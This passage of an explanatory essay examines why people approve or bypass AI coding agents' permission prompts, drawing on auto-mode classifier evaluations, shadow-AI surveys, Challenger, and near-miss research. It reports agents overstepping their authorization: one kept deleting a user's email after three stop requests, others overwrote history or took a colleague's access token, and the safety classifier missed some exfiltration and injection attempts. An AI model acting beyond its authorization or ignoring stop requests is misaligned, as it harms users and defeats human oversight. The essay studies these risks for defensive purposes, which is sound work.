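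The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of these rules about as broad as allowing everything. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. Someone who writes a broad rule after many prompts may mainly want the prompts to stop.

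### Why people stop looking

Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Researchers who study warnings had seen the same thing long before coding agents existed. They call it habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Böhme and Köpsell that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought when it resembles familiar ones. The design of warnings also matters a great deal, and in the experiments for *Are You Sure?*, security warnings often made people trust the agent more.

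A related problem is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less when it has worked well or when they are busy with something else. Better warnings would not fully solve this, because a user who has seen an agent succeed 200 times has good reason to relax. When a machine does the routine work, the people supervising it also lose the practice they would need to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation".

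In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) saw something like complacency in programmers working with a coding agent. One interviewee said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 programmers six Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the supplied tests did not catch. The programmers found and fixed only 28 of 71 flaws, and for 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

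Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the flawed task came right after one in which the tests had failed, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one, so the pattern needs another test. It fits the steep decline in Anthropic's experiment, where testers saw long runs of harmless prompts.

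Beginners in Python fixed about 17% of the hidden flaws and advanced programmers 57%, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between success and experience with agents. If this carries over to commands, a safety researcher who knows the shell well should catch more dangerous ones than the average tester, but having watched hundreds of agent sessions may not make much difference.

### Approving less and interrupting more

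People hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while at 750 sessions the share was over 40%. If these users had simply stopped supervising, they should also have interrupted the agent less. But interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in.)

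Anthropic suggests that new users check each action before it runs and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a sensible use of limited attention, because someone who glances at an agent's progress every few minutes and knows what trouble looks like may well notice more than someone approving their eightieth command.

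The company also mentions less flattering explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people were probably just changing a setting they had never wanted. Users who no longer see approval prompts can't correct the agent by refusing an action, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, which weren't counted as interruptions.

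Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). As far as the published reasons show, most interruptions were not about danger. They are good evidence that users were paying attention to the work, but weaker evidence that users would have noticed a risky command in time.

Stepping in also works only if the person is there and the damage happens slowly. Yue was watching her agent and told it to stop three times, but it kept deleting her email until she reached the computer. Anthropic calls supervision by interruption "fallible" as well, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice the agent drifting off course. Noticing gets harder as agents work for longer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions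 in auto mode than it did under the old default.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Auto mode lets low-risk steps, such as reading files, proceed and sends most shell commands and other riskier actions to a second model. This model sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. A quick first check leans toward blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

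In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine). With so few cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

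Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it said that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. The two statements are compatible because the August comparison was with manual review as users typically do it, and few of them seem to check every action carefully.

Auto mode does much worse when the user's instructions are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 81% (115 of 142) of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode with changes that, after the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it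 with artificial examples, reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were a different kind of test, so the improvement doesn't show how far the 81% has fallen. The 89% from the tester experiment isn't a reliable guide for vague instructions either, because that experiment used clearly dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged for review by its safety systems. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People working on important systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

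Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But auto mode may account for only a small part of this result, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. In bypass mode, which lacks auto mode's protection, the average success rate against them was 0.09%.

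A second model is also less useful if it only passes the decision back to a person. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and flagged all seven that went beyond the task. People then saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they still approved 46% of the flagged actions. The prompts described each action neutrally and did not recommend refusing it. Claude Code's auto mode avoids much of this problem by blocking the action rather than asking a person.

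### When reviewing is worth the time

Whether a person should read every prompt depends on how long it takes and how much harm it prevents. In this example, only the catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment, and the other inputs are invented. Suppose an agent asks a researcher for approval 100 times an hour, each prompt takes 5 seconds, and a dangerous command that gets through destroys 40 hours of the researcher's work.

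Reviewing takes 500 seconds, or 0.139 hours, out of every hour of use. When a dangerous command does appear, the researcher has a 13.6% chance of catching it, which saves 0.136 × 40 = 5.44 hours on average. If *p* is the share of hours in which a dangerous command appears, reviewing pays only when

*p* × 5.44 > 0.139

So *p* has to be more than about 2.6%, or one hour in 39. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so the threshold is about one dangerous command every two weeks. Most people would probably stop using an agent that tried to destroy a week's work that often. With these inputs, a researcher who risks only their own files can reasonably skip the prompts.

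None of the studies above measured how often dangerous commands appear in ordinary work, and the threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Reviewing pays if a dangerous command appears in more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% of hours |
| 16 prompts an hour instead of 100 | 0.4% of hours |
| 16 seconds per prompt and a 45% catch rate | 2.5% of hours |
| Auto mode has already screened the commands | 61% of hours |
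| A loss of 400 hours instead of 40 | 0.26% of hours |

Slower reading barely changes the threshold, because the extra time cancels out the extra catches. It would also take up 27 minutes of every hour, which hardly anyone would put up with. The 16 seconds and the 45% are the results for an ordinary prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

Cutting the number of prompts helps much more, if the removed ones were harmless. Anthropic found its sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, which would leave 16 of the 100. People would probably read those 16 more carefully, so the real threshold could be lower than 0.4%.

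Reading every prompt after auto mode has screened the commands looks like a waste of time in this example, because auto mode missed only 116 of the 1,053 commands and testers caught just 6 of those. The result is weak evidence about vague instructions, where auto mode misses far more, or about production databases, where Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

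Whether review is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a dangerous command would destroy 400 hours of work, 4 of them the researcher's and 396 their colleagues'. Counting everyone's time, review saves more time than it takes if such a command appears in more than 0.26% of hours. Counting only the researcher's time, the threshold is 25.5%. If the true figure were 1%, the researcher would spend 500 seconds of each hour on review to save an average of 20 seconds of their own work and 32 minutes of their colleagues'. A researcher who considered only their own losses would turn the prompts off, even though this would leave their colleagues much worse off.

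Even the lower threshold assumes that the researcher may risk colleagues' time as long as the total time saved exceeds the time lost. Some losses, such as the disclosure of private messages, can't sensibly be measured in hours.

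## Do security professionals break their own rules?

In surveys by several companies, many security professionals admitted to "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved. It is harder to tell whether they do this more than other people, or whether it does much harm. Employers set security rules partly because an employee who considers only their own losses will put colleagues and customers at risk. Security staff write many of these rules and know the reasons for them, so if knowledge made people careful, they should break the rules less than anyone.

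### What security staff admit to

The highest figures come from UpGuard (2025), which sells software for managing cyber risk. Its press release says that 90% of security leaders use unapproved AI tools at work and 68% use them in their daily work. Wright (2025), in *Shadow AI*, gives the higher figure as 88% and reports that UpGuard let people answer that they used such tools "occasionally for a specific one-off". Someone who tried an unapproved chatbot once would therefore count toward the higher figure but not the 68%.

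CIO Dive reported that UpGuard also found that more than 80% of workers in general used unapproved AI tools and about half did so regularly. Security leaders were slightly more likely to use such tools at all, and the gap was wider for regular use. But the two groups differed in more than their jobs. The 542 security leaders worked at companies with more than 200 employees in the United States, Canada, India and parts of the Asia-Pacific region. The 1,020 other workers lived in the United States and Britain, and UpGuard recruited them through a different survey company.

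The security group also consisted entirely of leaders, and leaders of every kind seem to use more shadow AI. In a TrustedTech survey, 62% of senior leaders admitted to using it, compared with 31% of employees who don't make decisions, according to TechRadar's *Could your CEO be the weakest link when it comes to AI*. This difference between ranks could easily explain the gap UpGuard found between security leaders and everyone else.

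A survey by the AI security company CalypsoAI (2025) points the other way. It reports that 42% of security industry workers knowingly use AI against company policy, while 52% of all office workers would break policy to make their jobs easier. SecurityInfoWatch's *Even Security Leaders Are Breaking AI Rules* instead describes the 42% as people who *would* use AI against policy if it made their work easier. This wording seems more likely to be correct because it matches the wording for all workers. If so, the figure measures willingness rather than behavior. The survey covered 1,002 American office workers in total, so the security group was probably small, and it may have included people who work in physical security.

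Mindgard, another AI security company, surveyed more than 500 cybersecurity professionals at two large conferences in 2025. SC UK reports that 24% of respondents used AI through personal accounts or unapproved browser extensions, far below UpGuard's 88%. Mindgard's question was narrower, since people can use unapproved tools in other ways. Its respondents may also have been less willing to admit to breaking rules at a professional event than in an online survey.

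Security staff were breaking similar rules before chatbots became their main temptation. In 2024 Next DLP, which sells software to prevent data leaks, surveyed about 250 security professionals at the same two conferences and found that 73% had used online software in the past year that their IT department had not provided. Yet 65% named data loss as a top risk, and 52% named data breaches. One in ten were certain that their organization had suffered a breach or lost data as a result. Many had little official guidance, since only 37% of security teams had developed clear policies for these tools and only 28% promoted approved alternatives, according to ITOps Times.

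All of these sponsors sell products that would help with the problem they describe, so they have a reason to ask broad questions and publicize the largest figure. People who attend security conferences are also not a random sample of the profession. "Unapproved" covers a lot of harmless behavior, such as asking a chatbot to explain a public research paper.

More worryingly, one in five of Mindgard's respondents had themselves entered sensitive information into AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Who's guarding the AI?*. In the CalypsoAI survey, 46% of the security group had submitted proprietary company information to an AI system, compared with 28% of all workers. Even these figures may include some safe behavior, because employers may have approved some of the tools for that information.

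### What the surveys say about agents

Using an unapproved chatbot also carries different risks from letting an agent act. A chatbot can leak what someone types into it, but an agent can delete files or send messages without further action by the user. An employee could run an approved coding agent in bypass mode on a work laptop without breaking any rule about unapproved tools. That employee would be taking a greater risk than a colleague who broke the rule by using an unapproved chatbot to reword a public announcement.

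Surveys from 2026 cover agents, but they mostly ask respondents about their organizations. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. In January the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than they need, and only 22% said their organizations applied access controls very consistently to agents (Security Point Break, 2026). Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*.

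These answers do suggest toleration, because the respondents know that agents have too much access, and some respondents could presumably reduce it. But a respondent may have objected and been overruled. UpGuard's finding that 23% of CISOs (chief information security officers) know of employees sharing passwords or other credentials with AI tools is ambiguous in the same way. A CISO has more power than most people to stop this, but may already have been trying to at the time of the survey.

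Most security teams say they keep a person in charge when they use AI in their official work. Darktrace, a cybersecurity company, reports that 70% of security professionals require human approval for AI actions in their security operations center, the team that watches for attacks and responds to them, while 14% let AI take some actions independently. Approval may catch few mistakes if the people giving it behave like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Still, the figures suggest that security staff don't hand over control wherever they can.

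In September 2026 the publisher O'Reilly asked 209 security professionals what worried them. Their top concern about agents was excessive permissions or the lack of an obvious owner, according to *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026). Only 11% worried about prompt injection, a share that O'Reilly's Mike Loukides considered too low. If that figure reflects how security staff judge their own agents, many may be underestimating one of the main ways an agent could harm someone other than its user.

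No published survey appears to have asked security staff how often they personally run an agent without permission prompts, or whether they have let one continue after seeing it do something they didn't ask for. The closest large survey of personal conduct is Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), but its 492 respondents came from fields such as sales, accounting and technical work. Okta, which sells identity and access software, asked whether they had ever used an AI tool for work "without explicit approval" from IT or security staff; 52% had, and 24% did so regularly. The question covered chatbots and agents together, so the results don't show how many respondents let an agent act.

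### When ignoring advice is rational

The surveys look paradoxical only if following a security rule is always sensible. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ordinary internet users were mostly right to ignore security advice, because following it took more of their time than it saved. Security experts had often thought users ignored the advice out of laziness or ignorance.

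Herley did not run an experiment. He compared the cost of following advice with published estimates of losses from online crime. Suppose an attack reaches 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours dealing with it. The average loss is then 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes, per user per year. Even advice that prevents every attack is worth following only if it takes less than about one second a day. More generally, if advice lowers the yearly chance of an attack by Δ*p* and an attack costs *H*, following the advice makes sense only when

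cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley estimated that phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving away passwords, cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. Reading web addresses carefully enough to spot fake sites would take time worth much more than that, even at the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, so the user's own loss was often close to zero.

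Herley thought experts made the mistake of describing the worst outcome of ignoring advice, while users responded to the average outcome. Phishing affected about 0.37% of users a year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average harm per user. A security professional who has learned to think in averages might therefore skip a precaution because they understand the risk. This resembles skipping an AI agent's permission prompts when the prompts are frequent and dangerous commands are rare.

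The argument is weaker for employees. Herley added up costs and losses across all users, but an employee who breaks a rule saves their own time and puts the employer's data at risk. Breaking the rule, like skipping permission prompts, could be rational for the employee but bad for the company.

The calculation also requires a reasonable estimate of how often attacks succeed. Herley complained that experts lacked this information about passwords, and nobody has good figures for accidents with agents. A security professional who decides that a precaution isn't worth the effort is therefore partly guessing.

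### Making up safer rules

Some people who break security rules take their own precautions instead. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. They were ordinary staff and lower-level managers in areas such as customer service, finance and IT, not the company's security experts. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and the interviewers did not press people to confess.

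All 118 employees knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 47 described security measures that slowed their work. One employee, who had no encrypted memory stick, copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterward, admitting that this "isn't perfect" but saying it was quicker than following the policy. Another 37 wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and then tried to keep the list safe.

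Kirlappos and colleagues called these workarounds "shadow security" because the official security team usually didn't see them. Employees often turned to them when the approved method was too slow or didn't work. Thirteen people described employees using a colleague's account because their own access took too long to arrange. One new team member waited about four months for access and received it shortly before leaving.

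The precautions could also give people a false sense of safety. For example, deleting a file from a memory stick may leave data that someone else can recover. The managers who guided their teams often knew little more than their teams did, and the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees had reported problems and felt that the company ignored them, so they had little reason to ask for a better rule.

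A researcher who runs an agent in bypass mode on a spare computer is doing something similar. Security professionals should be better than ordinary staff at noticing gaps in this setup, such as a forgotten login, but they still have to look for them.

### Reasons and excuses

In most of the workarounds that Kirlappos and colleagues describe, employees seemed to know their behavior was insecure and offered a justification. Criminologists call this kind of justification "neutralization". The person accepts the rule in general but argues that it doesn't apply this time, perhaps because nobody will get hurt or because the work has to get done. This lets them break the rule without thinking of themselves as careless.

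In interviews with 93 employees of two multinational companies, Beris, Beautement and Sasse found that both understanding of risk and emotions drove security behavior. Someone could therefore understand a rule and still break it out of frustration with it. In the CalypsoAI survey, a third of the security group said they felt no guilt about breaking AI rules.

The workers in Okta's survey gave more specific reasons. Eighty percent said using their own accounts was easier, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Approval was too slow or difficult for 57%, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval. These workers were not security staff, but security staff are probably at least as aware of the approval process as salespeople and accountants are.

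In the CalypsoAI survey, though, 48% of the security group said their company's AI policy was unclear. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization, found that half of leaders believed their organization had a formal AI program, but practitioners disagreed. An unclear policy can make it hard to comply, but people can also use it as an excuse when they never asked what it meant.

Clearer rules may reduce violations. In O'Reilly's survey, 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive AI policy said that co-workers widely put sensitive data into unapproved tools. The figure was 35% at companies with a basic policy and about the same at companies with no policy. But companies that write detailed policies probably also spend more on training and approved tools, and their employees may have more reason to hide what they do. Respondents were also describing their co-workers,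 so the survey doesn't show whether security staff themselves became more careful.

An excuse can be true. Someone who says that running an agent on an empty virtual machine will do no harm is probably right. One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to ask whether the person would have acted differently if it were false. A researcher who says "it's only a test machine" but would have used the same settings on a work laptop was not relying on the machine's isolation.

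### Better judgment, overconfidence or greater need

Security professionals might break rules because they can tell when a rule is unnecessary. This fits Herley's argument, and some expertise clearly helps. Advanced Python programmers found far more hidden flaws in an agent's code than beginners did. People who handle sensitive data at work also tend to value digital security advice more in daily life. If better judgment were the main explanation, security professionals should mostly break rules where little can go wrong. But one in ten of Next DLP's respondents were certain that unauthorized tools had led to a breach or data loss, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

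UpGuard blames overconfidence. It found that people who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. Greg Pollock, its head of research, says in ChannelBuzz.ca's *68% of security leaders admit to unauthorized AI usage* that experts and executives feel they have the authority "to exempt themselves from the rules". He also says that training increases shadow AI use, but a correlation can't show that training is the cause. People who use AI heavily may seek out training or be sent to it by their employers. UpGuard also asked people how well they understood the requirements but didn't test their understanding. To show overconfidence, it would have needed to find that their judgments were wrong more often than they expected.

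Greater access to AI and greater need for it explain more of the results with fewer assumptions. The share of IT and security professionals whose organizations actively use AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% to 78% in one year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. People with more uses for AI have more occasions to break rules about it. Security staff also have to evaluate new tools, and a CISO who uses an unapproved tool may be the person who would have approved it. Seniority probably matters too, since fewer people check what leaders do. But "need" can make the behavior sound more necessary than it is, since the most common reason in both the UpGuard and Okta surveys was that unapproved tools were easier to use.

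On the current evidence, access and convenience probably explain most of the difference between security leaders and other workers, if there is a real difference. Overconfidence may well play a part, but these surveys did not measure it. All three explanations could apply to the same person, who might need an agent for a task, judge most of its actions correctly and be too confident about the rest.

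A company could learn much more from its own records. It would need to compare security staff with other employees of the same rank who do similar amounts of AI work, and record which tools they used, what data or systems the tools could reach, and what went wrong. It could then give some teams an approved tool that was as easy to use as the unapproved ones. In a separate test, both groups could judge the same set of agent commands, some of them dangerous, and rate their confidence in each decision. The explanations predict different results:

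| What the company measures | Better judgment | Overconfidence | Access and need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per violation by security staff | Lower than among other staff | As high or higher | About the same |
| Violations at equal rank and workload | Mostly on low-risk tasks | On risky tasks too | About as many as other staff |
| Confidence about test commands | Roughly matches accuracy | Exceeds accuracy | No particular pattern |
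| Effect of an equally easy approved tool | Depends on which rules they consider unnecessary | Little change | Large drop in violations |

The test with dangerous commands would be especially useful for AI safety researchers. Many of them run agents on their own laptops, where there may be no employer's rule to break, but they can still be too confident in their own judgment.

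## How does breaking a safety rule come to seem normal?

Convenience can explain why someone breaks a security rule once, but not how breaking it becomes so routine that people stop thinking of it as an exception. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that change at NASA and called it the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard. Writers on AI agents often borrow the term but usually leave out the finding that surprised Vaughan most.

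### Damage that NASA learned to expect

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked from one of the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the shuttle. Each booster was built in segments joined together, and rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep the gas from escaping through the joints.

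Engineers had not expected the gas to damage the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. By January 1986 the shuttle had returned safely from all 24 of its flights. According to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, seven of those flights had damage in the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. In January 1985, after a launch at 53°F, gas got past the main O-ring in two joints. That April, it burned through a main O-ring in a different kind of joint and began to wear away the backup.

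Engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, handled the damage in a repeating sequence:

1. Engineers found unexpected damage on boosters that had returned from a flight.
2. They reported it, and NASA reviewed it officially.
3. After analysis and tests, the reviewers concluded that the risk was acceptable.
4. The shuttle flew again and returned, and that amount of damage became part of what engineers expected.
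5. They judged the next damage against this new baseline instead of the original expectation of none.

In a 2002 paper quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, Vaughan explains why the sequence was hard to break. The justification for accepting the first damage became a precedent. Engineers added tests and detail to it each time damage recurred, so the case for flying looked stronger as the damage accumulated.

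The signs of danger were also easy to discount. After the first damage, engineers found and corrected a cause, and the next five flights had no such damage. When damage seemed to come from rare conditions, such as unusual cold in Florida, engineers could assume those conditions would not return. Once they had predicted some damage, finding it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. Vaughan thinks the same damage on one mission, or on several in quick succession, might have forced NASA to reconsider. But it occurred over several years, on a vehicle that had problems with many parts on every flight.

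### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, so the damage did not obviously depend on cold. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. At liftoff it was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

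The engineers could have made a better case with data they already had. Among the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered, all 4 that launched below 65°F had joint damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. But the discussion that night focused on flights with damage, and the pattern is hard to see without the others.

The engineers were also arguing against years of official reviews, some of which relied on their own work. The group had repeatedly judged the damage acceptable and now had one evening to find a reason to reverse that judgment.

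### NASA mostly followed its rules

Vaughan had written about corporate crime, and she chose Challenger because it looked like a case of managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. About halfway through a year of reading the commission's evidence, she decided she had made "a tremendous mistake", as she told the journalist John Davies in 1996. The supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

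Managers had issued waivers that let the shuttle fly despite known problems. Waivers were a formal NASA procedure, as Vaughan explains in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, but the commission thought managers had casually waived safety requirements. She concluded that their analyses and the successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that flying was safe, so nobody had been playing "Russian roulette".

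In Vaughan's account, the people at NASA followed a procedure that gradually changed what they considered safe, so they did not know better. Popular versions often reverse this finding. Schneier, who writes about computer security, describes a process in which "flagrant violations of procedure become normal" even though everyone involved knows better. Willison summarizes the idea as organizations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols".

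Stricter enforcement helps when people break rules they know are right, but it would have done little for a group that was already following its rules. An AI lab with a careful review process could have the same problem. Suppose a team repeatedly asks to give an agent slightly more access. If the reviewers compare each request only with the previous approval, they can approve many small increases and end up with a level of access they would have refused at the start.

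Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book, a piece of foam insulation struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. The investigators' findings resembled those about Challenger. "I can't believe we did this again," a woman in tears told Vaughan at a NASA luncheon afterward.

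### The pilots who stopped checking

The popular version fits another accident much better. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the plane is parked. They would have discovered the mistake if they had tested the controls before takeoff, as their checklist required.

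The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reports that the same two pilots had skipped the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The share is closer to 99% according to data from the plane's recorder, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015), which show only two complete checks and 16 partial ones. The pilots did at least a partial check before 8 of the first 14 recorded takeoffs, but before only 10 of the remaining 162, including the last.

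The NTSB called this "intentional, habitual noncompliance". NASA officials had reviewed the O-ring damage and changed what they accepted, whereas the pilots at Bedford stopped following a written rule that had not changed.

Both pilots died, so the NTSB could only suggest reasons. People who repeat a check for years without finding anything may come to see it as unimportant. These two pilots almost always flew with each other, so neither had to explain the habit to a new colleague. One of them was also the chief pilot, responsible for enforcing the company's procedures. The company had passed a safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch the crew fly, and the company had no program for examining flight data.

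A researcher using an agent alone has even less supervision than those pilots had. Many agent programs log each session, much as the plane's recorder kept its data, but a log helps catch a bad habit only if someone reads it.

The pilots also reacted slowly once they noticed the problem. When the captain said the lock was on, they had about 11 seconds left to begin stopping and still stay on the pavement. Instead, one of them apparently tried to release the lock, which was almost impossible at that speed. The NTSB attributes the delay partly to surprise. Someone who plans to stop an agent "if anything goes wrong" may likewise lose time trying to fix the problem while the agent continues.

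The Bedford crew was extreme, but other crews skipped the check too. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports on a later study of 143,756 business flights from 2013 through 2015, which found that crews did not complete the check on about 18% of them. Almost all of those roughly 26,000 flights presumably ended safely, which made it easy to keep skipping the check.

### What people learn from a lucky escape

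People can become more willing to take a risk even after something almost goes wrong. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, to failure or to a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a success and after a near miss, but clearly differently after a failure.

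Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt less at risk, although they didn't necessarily think failure had become less likely. A safety researcher could likewise sensibly estimate how likely an agent is to do damage and still feel too relaxed about it.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, asked participants how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. Some learned of an earlier storm that had almost caused a disaster but did no harm. They were less likely to take protective measures than people who had no such information, or who learned of a near miss with obvious bad effects. Dillon's *Close encounters* attributes this to whether people see a near miss as a disaster they avoided, which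 reassures them, or as one that almost happened, which makes them more careful.

Many unsanctioned agent actions can be seen as either resourcefulness or a narrow escape. Suppose an agent can't log in, finds a colleague's access token and uses it to finish its task. The agent looks resourceful if the user sees only the finished task, but the same event looks like a narrow escape if the user also sees a list of everything the agent could have deleted with the token.

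Other experiments have found weaker or different effects. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which a total of 841 students repeatedly chose a house in a simulated world. When a disaster struck nearby houses but missed their own, the share who moved rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 45 to 53 points when it hit their own house. A near miss therefore made people slightly more cautious. These students knew the exact risks and could see the damaged houses on a map, so they had less reason to conclude that they had never been in danger.

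*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how people bought and sold insurance in an experimental market but not how they valued risks individually. An apparent change in a person's attitude to risk may therefore be partly a response to what they expect other people to do.

Safety professionals might be less easily falsely reassured by near misses. AIHA's *interpreting near misses* describes them as "nearly alone" in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before an accident. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people who worked for NASA also rated the lucky manager nearly the same as the successful one. It is unknown whether AI safety researchers would do better. These experiments also used hypothetical decisions or small stakes, so they are weak evidence about how someone would protect their own files.

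### What a clean record proves

Most agent sessions end without even a near miss, and a long series of them can feel like proof of safety. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of doing serious damage on each run, and one run does not affect another. The chance of *n* runs without damage is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent has a 1% chance of causing damage on each run, the chance of 100 runs without damage is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If many people each ran such an agent 100 times, more than a third could truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong.

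The same formula gives an upper bound on how dangerous an agent with a clean record might be. After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

The result is about 3%, and dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation for any long record.

| Clean runs | Chance of this record if the failure rate is 1% | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
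|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last one. That record alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 12%.

A clean record is still some evidence of safety. An agent that fails on 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, while one that fails on 0.1% has a 90% chance. Someone who had considered those two rates equally likely should, after 100 clean runs, give the lower one a probability of about 71%. This justifies trusting the agent somewhat more, but leaves about a 29% chance that it fails ten times as often.

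The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Summer Yue's test inbox had probably never triggered the compaction that lost her instruction to wait, so her weeks of success there may have included no relevant runs. With *n* = 0, the upper bound is 100%. Similarly, NASA had never launched a shuttle at a temperature near 36°F.

Earlier runs can also become less relevant when the agent gets a new model, a new task or access to another account. Attackers make past runs even less reliable as evidence. A hundred sessions without a successful prompt injection may mean that the agent resists attacks, or that nobody has attacked it. Once someone finds an attack that works, they can use it against many users at once, so the earlier failure rate no longer predicts future failures.

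People can lower the upper bound on the failure rate by combining their records with those of other users, but only if the others use similar settings and report their failures. A clean record is also weak evidence of how much damage a failure would do, so an upper bound of 3% might be acceptable for a spare laptop and far too high for a production database.

### Is the AI industry doing the same thing?

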